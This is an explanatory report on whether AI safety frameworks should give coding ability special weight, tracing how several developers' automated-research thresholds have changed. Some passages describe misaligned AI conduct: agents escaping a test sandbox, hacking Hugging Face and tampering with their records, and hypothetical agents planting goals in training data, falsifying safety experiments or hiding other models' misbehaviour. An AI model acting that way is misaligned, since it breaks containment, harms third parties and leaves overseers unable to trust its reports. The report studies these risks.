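# Should dangerous-capability thresholds give software engineering ability special weight?

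## Background: capability thresholds, coding and AI research

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models states which model abilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The practice is no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers defined by what a model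 can do.

People disagree about whether these frameworks should give a model's coding skill priority over the other abilities they list. Those in favor argue that coding skill leads to AI that does AI research, and that faster AI research would bring every other danger sooner.

### How a threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a developer first describes a threat. For biological weapons, the threat might be a person with an undergraduate science degree who uses a model's advice to make and release a known pathogen. The threshold is the level of ability at which that becomes a real prospect, such as when the model gives such a person significant help. The developer then tests the model for that ability. Anthropic, for example, ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested it on the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark.

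If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. It protects the model's weights (the learned numbers, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model) against more skilled thieves, and it adds filters and access rules to keep users from reaching the dangerous ability. Nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

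The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks, which records a preliminary consensus among the industry body's member firms, describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. A test score is in turn a proxy for the capability, and sometimes a poor one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer can therefore add an early-warning trigger to avoid discovering too late that a model has crossed a threshold. The trigger is a lower, easily measured level that starts closer testing but does not itself require the full safeguards.

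The threats that appear most often in the twelve frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Coding is not among them, but it counts indirectly because automated research and hacking both involve programming. It may count for more than anyone intended, because current tests for automated research mostly measure coding. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering and measure little of a model's ability to generate or rank research ideas. A developer that relies on those benchmarks gives coding extra weight in practice, whatever its framework contains.

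### One project, several abilities

"Coding" covers a good deal, and AI research covers more, so it helps to follow one ordinary project from start to finish.

A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Late in training, it predicts much of that text nearly perfectly. Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that its training method wastes computing power on these easy passages and wants to use that power on harder ones instead.

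Someone first had to judge this idea more promising than the dozen others on the team's list. That judgement takes research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. The team needs it again when deciding how large the trial models should be and how many runs would convince a sceptic. It also has to notice that sorting easy passages from hard ones uses computing power, which a fair comparison must count as part of the new method's total.

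Next the team needs a program that scores each passage, stores the scores and feeds the filtered text to the training job. The software engineering consists of writing this program, changing the older code that it breaks, and debugging the result. A good programmer who knew little about neural networks could do most of this from a clear specification. The same programmer would need help with the ML engineering, which is software engineering applied to training, tuning, testing and serving machine-learning models. The filter has to run inside a job that spans hundreds of chips without slowing them down. The learning rate, which governs how far the model adjusts at each step, probably needs retuning because the model now sees harder text. If a run becomes unstable, someone has to work out whether the filter caused it.

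When the results arrive, the small trial model reaches its usual quality with 6% less computing power. The saving may be noise, or it may be real but vanish in a model a hundred times larger. Deciding whether to believe the figure, and whether to spend another month on it, again takes taste. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the real-world bottlenecks that benchmark scores leave out: researchers work with ambiguous goals and need a long time to learn whether a change to the algorithm improved the model.

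Several accounts of AI research draw a similar line between engineering and research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, separates the tasks of research engineers, who implement and monitor experiments and fix bugs, from those of research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. It also ranks the work by difficulty, from engineering, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also separates engineering from research, and describes taste as knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In what follows, "implementation" means software and ML engineering together, and "taste" means choosing what to work on, designing experiments and interpreting results.

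The line between engineering and research is blurry in places. Chan and colleagues count writing and debugging code as part of designing an experiment, while Toner and colleagues assign the design to the scientist and the code to the engineer. Toner and colleagues also concede that planning a new software system can demand more sophistication than running a simple experiment. Engineering also requires judgement, since Anthropic finds its models weak at choosing goals there as well as in research.

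Automated AI research means AI systems doing this work, in part or in full. If a model wrote the filter and monitored the runs, the project would be partly automated. It would be fully automated if the model also picked the idea and decided what to conclude from the 6%, with no person involved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) places the companies somewhere in between. It says that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and on some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

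### From coding skill to faster progress

The case for giving coding special weight depends on a chain of four quantities:

- **Coding skill** is how well models do on programming tasks.
- **The share of work done by AI** is how much of the labour of AI research models take over.
- **Labour uplift** is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it.
- **The rate of AI progress** is how fast the capabilities of new models rise.

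Each link is supposed to raise the next, and since better models also write better code, the chain can become a loop. But a large rise in one link can leave the next almost unchanged. Some invented numbers for the training-method team show how this can happen.

Suppose a team spends 60 hours of staff time on each project, 36 on implementation and 24 on taste. The staff can prepare ten projects a month, and the team's share of the company's computing cluster can run twelve. The team then gets a model that makes implementation ten times faster, and later one that makes it a hundred times faster.

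| | No AI | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours on implementation, per project | 36 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Staff hours on taste, per project | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Share of the original hours that AI takes over | 0% | 54% | 59% |
| Labour uplift | 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Projects the staff can prepare in a month | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Projects the cluster can run in a month | 12 | 12 | 12 |
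| Projects finished in a month | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Between the middle column and the right-hand one, coding speed rises tenfold and labour uplift rises by about 13%, but the number of finished projects doesn't change. The team finishes only a fifth more projects than it would with no AI. The rate of progress may rise by less than that if the extra ideas are weaker than the ones the team would have tried anyway.

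Computer scientists call the uplift part of this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For the team, *p* is 0.6, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*) = 2.5, however large *s* grows.

That ceiling rises steeply as the share of work left to people shrinks. It is 2.5 when AI can speed up 60% of the work, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. Work could therefore accelerate a good deal while people still do some of it. METR (2026) faulted Anthropic for leaving this possibility out of the argument in its February risk report. The share left to people is therefore also a better guide to the possible speed-up than the quality of the code.

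The ceiling also depends on how far abundant work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which research capacity with unlimited AI labour has a maximum of *L*(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)). Here *L* is human labour, *α* can be read as the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how readily tasks substitute for one another. At *σ* = 0 they cannot, and the formula gives Amdahl's 2.5 for the team. At *σ* = 0.5 it gives 6.25, since a team with abundant code can, for instance, build tools that get more out of each hour of thinking. Even so, the tasks that only people can do may shrink so slowly that they take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine its overall pace.

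The table's assumptions understate how much a model that codes a hundred times faster would speed up research. A real team with twenty-five prepared projects would run the best twelve, find ways to test ideas on smaller models, or have the AI rewrite the training code so that each run uses less of the cluster. The model would probably have improved at other tasks as well, so the 24 hours the table assigns to research taste would probably shrink too.

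Still, in practice, gains in coding do not seem to carry over fully to research. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the true gain and says human review of the code has become a new bottleneck. Such surveys are also weak evidence. METR judged that the staff survey in the February risk report gave little information about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

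Experts disagree about how much gets through the chain. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe repeatedly misunderstood each other because they had different pictures in mind. Some expected an explosion, in which AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the work and the faster progress soon makes it possible to automate the tasks that had resisted automation. In a more pessimistic version of this picture, automation keeps spreading, but the discoveries it yields are too small to drive the next round, and capabilities level off. Others had Amdahl's law in mind. Another picture was an "expanding pie", in which research keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast while humans remain central. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) leans towards the explosion. It acknowledges that diminishing returns,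 hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs could slow progress, but concludes from evidence it calls preliminary and sometimes mixed that automation could overcome these obstacles.

### The question

The question is whether a model's software engineering ability should count for more than other abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, breaking into a network or designing a good experiment, when a developer or government decides which safeguards the model needs. Whether anyone should restrict coding models is a separate matter. Someone who thinks coding ability should count for more could still leave every programmer's coding assistant alone and ask only for tighter security around the model weights and closer testing inside the company. People who disagree may be just as worried about automated research, but think it is better to measure the automation itself than one of its ingredients.

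METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same month, estimated that the company's pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

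## Ways to give coding special weight, and what company frameworks do

A safety framework could give coding ability special weight in five ways, some far more burdensome for developers than others. Suppose a company trains a model that can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours, while its predecessor could only manage four-hour tasks. Suppose also that the new model is no better than its predecessor at biology, hacking or designing experiments.

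### Five meanings of special weight

The most demanding option is to give coding its own threshold. The framework sets a level of skill, such as the ability to complete sixteen-hour programming tasks, and any model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards, whatever its other results. The company in the example would have to tighten security around the weights, and perhaps delay the release, because of the programming tests alone. To justify that, it would have to believe that this level of skill is dangerous in itself, or that it leads to danger so reliably that waiting for more evidence would be a mistake.

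An early-warning trigger can use the same test but requires less of the company. At sixteen hours, the company might try the model on real research projects and prepare stronger safeguards in case it needs them. If the closer tests find nothing, it can release the model as planned. A false alarm takes up some weeks of the evaluators' time, whereas one at a full threshold could prevent a product launch.

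A company could also combine its test results into one danger score and give coding more weight. Suppose it runs four tests, each scored out of 100, and requires stronger safeguards at an average of 55. A new model gets 80 for coding, 40 for experiment design, 30 for biology and 50 for hacking. Its plain average is 50, but if coding counts double, the average is 56 and the model needs the stronger safeguards. A second model scores 20 for coding, 70 for biology and the same on the other two tests. Its plain average is 45, and counting coding double lowers that to 40. The company would rate the second model as safer because it is a poor programmer, even though its biological knowledge is much more dangerous. The only good fix I know of is to score each danger separately, which is how the main company frameworks work.

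With a lower bar for safeguards, the company keeps the threshold at automated research but can act on weaker evidence than it would accept for other dangers. For example, it might strengthen safeguards for biology once trials show that the model helps novices, but strengthen those for automated research as soon as it can no longer show that the model falls short of the threshold. The company therefore accepts more false alarms about automated research than about other dangers.

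The least demanding option is to test more often. Thresholds and safeguards stay the same, but the company might test coding and research ability every month, for example, and biology every six months. This shortens the time a dangerous model can go unnoticed, but has no other effect unless someone acts on the results.

### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic has tried several of these since it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, an early-warning trigger that prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically change safeguards. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made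 the change because these abilities, at the levels first considered, did not warrant the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the checkpoint as the ability to perform, without help, a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The table lists it alongside the AI research thresholds that Anthropic has used since. "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" are Anthropic's names for levels of safeguards. ASL-3 security protects model weights from theft by non-state attackers, and ASL-4 security protects them from theft by states.

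| | What the model must do | What Anthropic then plans or commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (2024) | A wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks | Aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update, start testing for the full thresholds |
| AI R&D-4 (March 2025) | All the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
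| AI R&D-5 (March 2025) | Dramatically accelerate AI progress, to about two years' worth in one | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |
| Automated R&D (version 3.4, July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports |

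Anthropic used the software checkpoint mainly to rule out danger. If a model could not do the two-to-eight-hour tasks, the company considered that enough to conclude it had not reached either research threshold. This inference is sound as long as any model that can automate research can also do a few hours of programming. Success on the tasks doesn't show that a model has reached a threshold, since many people can do a few hours of programming but could not run a research project. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, similarly states that some of the company's evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

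A test of this kind stops being useful once models pass it. The company then has to judge directly whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is close to setting a lower bar for safeguards, because Anthropic did some of the work that the threshold would have required while holding that the model had not crossed it.

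Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy, and it has revised the research threshold twice since. Under version 3.4, a model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model that wrote flawless code but could not choose experiments would not meet this condition, because it could not replace the scientists.

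The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise have predicted, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. "Plausible" is a fairly low standard of proof, and "expect" allows the company to act on a forecast. But using two baselines makes the test harder to meet, since one unusually fast stretch in the past permanently raises the required rate.

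### What doubling the pace means

A footnote in version 3.4 explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power for training, and better algorithms make each unit of it go 3 times as far. The result is a ninefold "effective scale-up", as if the developer had used 9 times the computing power with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so the total is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. An eighteenfold year would be about 1.3 times the normal pace.

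The example also shows roughly how much automation would have to achieve. AI that does research improves algorithms but doesn't directly produce more chips. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). So on these figures, automation would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace overall. AI might also help the company obtain or use chips, in which case a smaller speedup in algorithmic progress would be enough.

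The 2025 threshold, AI R&D-5, used the same arithmetic with a different baseline. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year and algorithmic efficiency by 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run added another factor of 3. Together these give a combined factor of about 35 a year, which the company put at roughly 1,000 over two years.

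None of this is the same as doubling what researchers get done. Anthropic's February 2026 wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could be read that way. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress itself, the last link in the chain described earlier.

The July revision addresses a harder case, in which new ideas are getting scarcer and progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools. The tools double that rate, so the measured pace of progress stays the same even though it is twice what it would be without AI. Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as crossed, because if the two effects keep cancelling out, there is a strong argument that the trend will continue and not accelerate. That seems right, but it depends on the slowdown from other causes continuing. If the company found a productive new line of research, or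 a large new cluster came online, the pace could jump without any change in the model. Anthropic concedes that the threshold, which is intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Coding can gain unintended weight here too. The doubling applies to the "aggregate capabilities" of AI, so if coding tests make up much of the measure, rapid progress in coding will look like rapid progress in AI overall.

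### What follows when a model crosses

Anthropic's commitments have also become less automatic. Under version 2.2, the company had to have the required safeguards in place before it trained or deployed a model above a threshold, unless a competitor went ahead without them. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the research threshold, the industry-wide recommendations include security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, and protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone, since a pause by one careful developer might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It promises to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it lacks that lead but all the relevant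 competitors have strong safety measures.

Anthropic's reporting rules still include a form of more frequent testing. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a new model can trigger an additional analysis between reports. For publicly released models, the trigger covers weapons, misalignment and automated research. For models used only internally, it covers misalignment and automated research but not weapons. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks in either area than earlier models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. This gives AI research modest special weight, which makes sense because a model can speed up research without being released.

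Version 3.4 no longer contains the software checkpoint, but Anthropic says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that would trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. A coding test would be an obvious candidate. It would require more than the old checkpoint, which led mostly to more testing and preparation, but less than the full threshold.

### OpenAI: from engineer to scientist

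The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023) placed AI research in a broad category called Model Autonomy, alongside the ability to survive and replicate without human help. A model could reach the High level by carrying out open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, if that work would be a significant step towards self-improvement. It could reach the Critical level by conducting research entirely by itself, for example by finding and validating a way to train models with half the computing power. Critical therefore already depended on research results, while High involved a good deal of engineering.

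OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement a separate category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI's reasons were that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a distinct danger that might be impossible to undo, and that the company uses different tests for self-improvement than for autonomy.

A model now reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This is the closest any current wording comes to a coding threshold, since such an engineer handles implementation and leaves most questions of research taste to the researcher. But OpenAI defines the level by the effect on its researchers, so a model that passed every coding test but went unused because nobody trusted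 its output would not obviously qualify.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires fully automated AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two indicators of it. The leading indicator, which should appear before the dangerous change, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator, which appears only once the change is under way, is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 would have to take about four weeks.

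*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the lagging indicator comes much too late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months bring about three years' worth of progress, all of which could arrive before the threshold takes effect. It also criticises OpenAI for never defining a "generational improvement" or saying how many months "several" is. Both complaints seem fair. The one about lateness has less force against the framework as a whole, because a superhuman research agent would trigger Critical by itself and might appear earlier. But OpenAI gives no test for such an agent, so it might not recognise one in time. The post also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. The gap is real, but OpenAI times the interval between generations of its models, while Anthropic measures how far capabilities rise in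 a year.

At High, OpenAI requires fewer safeguards for self-improvement than for biology or cybersecurity. It requires strong security controls for all three. For biology it also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and for cybersecurity it adds both those and safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. For self-improvement it requires only the security controls, and explains that by High it needs to have made significant progress on the larger investments that Critical will demand. At Critical, OpenAI halts further development in every category until it has specified adequate safeguards.

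EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, received a High rating for self-improvement. It also received High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 wording, the self-improvement rating added no requirements beyond those of the biology rating. An ability can therefore have its own threshold without carrying much weight.

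The criteria in the same framework can be used to judge whether software engineering should have its own category. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Coding is easy to measure, probably easier than any other ability on the list. But every convincing path from coding to severe harm involves hacking or automated research, and OpenAI already tracks both. To justify a separate category for coding, someone would have to identify a further danger or argue that measuring coding ability would reveal these two dangers sooner than their own tests do.

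OpenAI's legal framework gives coding a smaller role. It covers self-improvement under loss of control, which has three tiers, rather than in a separate category. One example for the lowest tier is a model that reliably completes well-defined coding tasks. One for the middle tier is a model that completes complex software projects from start to finish and can also hide flaws in code that survive expert review. The examples for the top tier describe outperforming the world's leading experts on varied, open-ended projects, and don't mention software. Coding is one of several pieces of evidence, along with deception and awareness of being tested. Of these documents, this framework comes closest to using a combined score, although OpenAI relies on judgement rather than fixed weights.

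OpenAI may be revising its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs that its next model might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI slowed its training and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still listed the same three categories and still reported tests for High self-improvement.

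### Google DeepMind, Magic and the developers without a threshold

Google DeepMind has never set a threshold for coding itself. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had one threshold for a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and another for a model that could cheaply automate the whole research process. In February 2025 the company changed the acceleration example to a doubling of AI progress compared with 2020–2024.

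Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version that September. Its acceleration threshold covers a model that has been used to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. Its automation threshold covers a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI algorithms, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind updated the announcement in April 2026, so details may have changed.

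The first version of Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold was based on what a model could do, while the third is based on what people have done with it. A test run before release can give evidence about whether a model meets the first version. To judge whether it meets the third, the company has to use the model for some time and then look at its own rate of progress. The third version also dropped the numerical example, which leaves the company more room to decide what "substantially" means.

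Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, is the exception. Its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy tied testing for dangerous capabilities to a coding score. If a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Magic would have to develop a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations before substantial further development or public release. The company could instead use private tests of software engineering as the trigger.

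This is an early-warning trigger, although a strict one, because it can delay a release while the company prepares its tests. Magic used a coding score of 50% as a rough sign that its models had become capable enough in general to be worth testing for other dangers, not as a sign of danger in itself. That is a reasonable choice for a small company that makes coding models and measures coding anyway. However, a fixed score becomes outdated quickly. By early 2025 several other developers' models had passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, so the trigger could no longer distinguish an unusually capable model from an ordinary one.

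Some developers have had no threshold for automated research. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control, without a separate level for AI research. A coding trigger would be a bigger step for such companies than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because they have no research threshold that it could serve as an early warning for.

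### Have thresholds moved away from coding?

Anthropic's threshold has clearly moved from a checkpoint of software tasks to the job of a junior researcher, and then to replacing the company's whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's started with acceleration and later changed from predicted to observed acceleration. OpenAI's changes are less consistent. Its High level shifted from work on a codebase to the effect on researchers, but its Critical level concerned automated research from the start, and the 2025 version added a measure of pace.

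Anthropic has explained its reasons most fully. It found that its early autonomy threshold required stronger safeguards too soon. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests change often. It later had trouble judging whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. The company argues that specific tests and job descriptions were poor proxies for the danger it had in mind, not that coding has stopped mattering to AI research.

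The newer thresholds track that danger more closely, but they are harder to apply. Anyone with the right test set can check whether a model completes eight-hour programming tasks as soon as the model is ready. A developer needs months of data, an agreed baseline and an estimate of progress without automation to establish that automation has doubled the pace. The developer holds most of that information and has a commercial interest in the answer.

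## Why faster AI research is treated as a danger, and whether it outranks weapons and hacking

The full case for giving coding special weight rests on four premises:

1. Automated AI research is a danger that deserves priority over the others in a safety framework.
2. Coding is most of what AI research needs, or the part that models master first.
3. Developers can measure coding early and reliably.
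4. A threshold on coding would leave enough time to act.

Someone who doubts premise 2 could still want a strict threshold for automated research itself. Rejecting premise 1 leaves little reason to care about the rest, unless coding matters for some other reason, such as hacking.

Premise 1 has considerable support among people who have thought about the subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share probably overstates support in the wider field, since the interviewers found many participants through papers on self-improvement or recommendations, and only 25 of 182 invitees took part. Academics were more sceptical than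 company researchers.

The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automated research would amplify every other risk. "It just speeds up other threat models," one participant said. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same reason, that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other listed threats develop very quickly. Those threats are chemical and biological weapons, and misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems. In principle, the threshold also covers automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess.

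### Three routes to harm

Faster AI research leaves less time to build safeguards. Suppose a company can see a dangerous biological ability coming 18 months ahead and needs 12 months to prepare filters and security. If AI progress doubles in pace, the warning shrinks to 9 months while the preparation still takes 12. The company must then hold the model back for three months or run it with weak protection. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this adaptation lag in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They add that governments could miss the change, because in 2025 the American and British testing institutes examined models only before public release, and a company can use a model for research long before that.

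Some defences would fall behind more than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think cyber defence might keep pace with attacks, since AI can speed up both, although slow-moving organisations would still hold defenders back. Defence looks harder in biology because, although AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture every dose of vaccine and give it to a patient.

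OpenAI went through a mild version of this in August 2026, when a few days of testing suggested that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, many of those jobs had still not resumed, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the systems being monitored. The company released the model in September. It cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for urgency, but did not say how much of that progress came from AI. A delay of some weeks was manageable, but if jumps in capability of this size came every month, the safeguards for one model would barely be in place before the next model needed more.

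Even if progress never sped up, staff at an AI company could also come to understand less about how it builds its models. If AI agents write the training data, run the safety experiments and summarise the results, staff have fewer chances to notice mistakes and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. An agent with goals its developers didn't intend could exploit this by planting the same goals in training data, falsifying a safety experiment, or failing to report bad behaviour in another model. Because each model helps to build the next, a single such model could corrupt all its successors, as Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

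There is some evidence that oversight can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They then tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This shows that current agents can escape containment and try to hide it. It is weaker evidence that agents would sabotage the models they help build, since these agents were taking a test, not building a model.

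Clymer and colleagues would say that AI agents do most of a company's research once losing them would reduce its output more than dismissing half its software engineers and researchers. A company could pass that point while progressing at its usual pace. Anthropic's test for whether the pace has doubled would then not detect the problem, and its other test, whether models could replace the whole research staff, might detect it late.

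The remaining route starts with a model being stolen or escaping. An ordinary stolen model stays roughly as capable as it was when it was taken, but one that can do AI research could improve itself, or let the thieves build something better without recruiting a team of experts. Clymer and colleagues reserve their higher threshold for this kind of ability. It covers AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, within a year for example, with the help of a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Most thieves would have far less than that, so the danger depends heavily on how much computing power AI research needs. Clymer and colleagues also concede that the spread of capable models can strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

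A separate worry is that faster AI research could shift the balance of power. If the leading developer becomes ten times faster, a rival six months behind would trail by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, and that rivals who saw it coming might act first.

### The software intelligence explosion

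How much time society would lose depends on whether faster research keeps speeding itself up. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that it could. They imagine AI that can do all the work of a company's researchers and assume a fixed supply of chips, so progress has to come from better algorithms, data and training methods. They call accelerating progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

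Full automation would first suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

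Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes four, twice as many as the first doubling, the pace stays the same.

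The returns to research effort, written *r*, are the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If each doubling of software takes *m* times as much work as the one before, *r* is 1/log₂(*m*).

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | *r* | Length of the first three doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 0.63 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | Progress fades |
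| Twice as much | 1 | 2, 2 and 2 months | Progress continues at a steady exponential rate |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.71 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Progress accelerates |

An explosion therefore requires *r* to be greater than 1. Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI that does all its own research, so the estimates come from the record of human researchers. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the estimate is 0.8, which would mean a fizzle. Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

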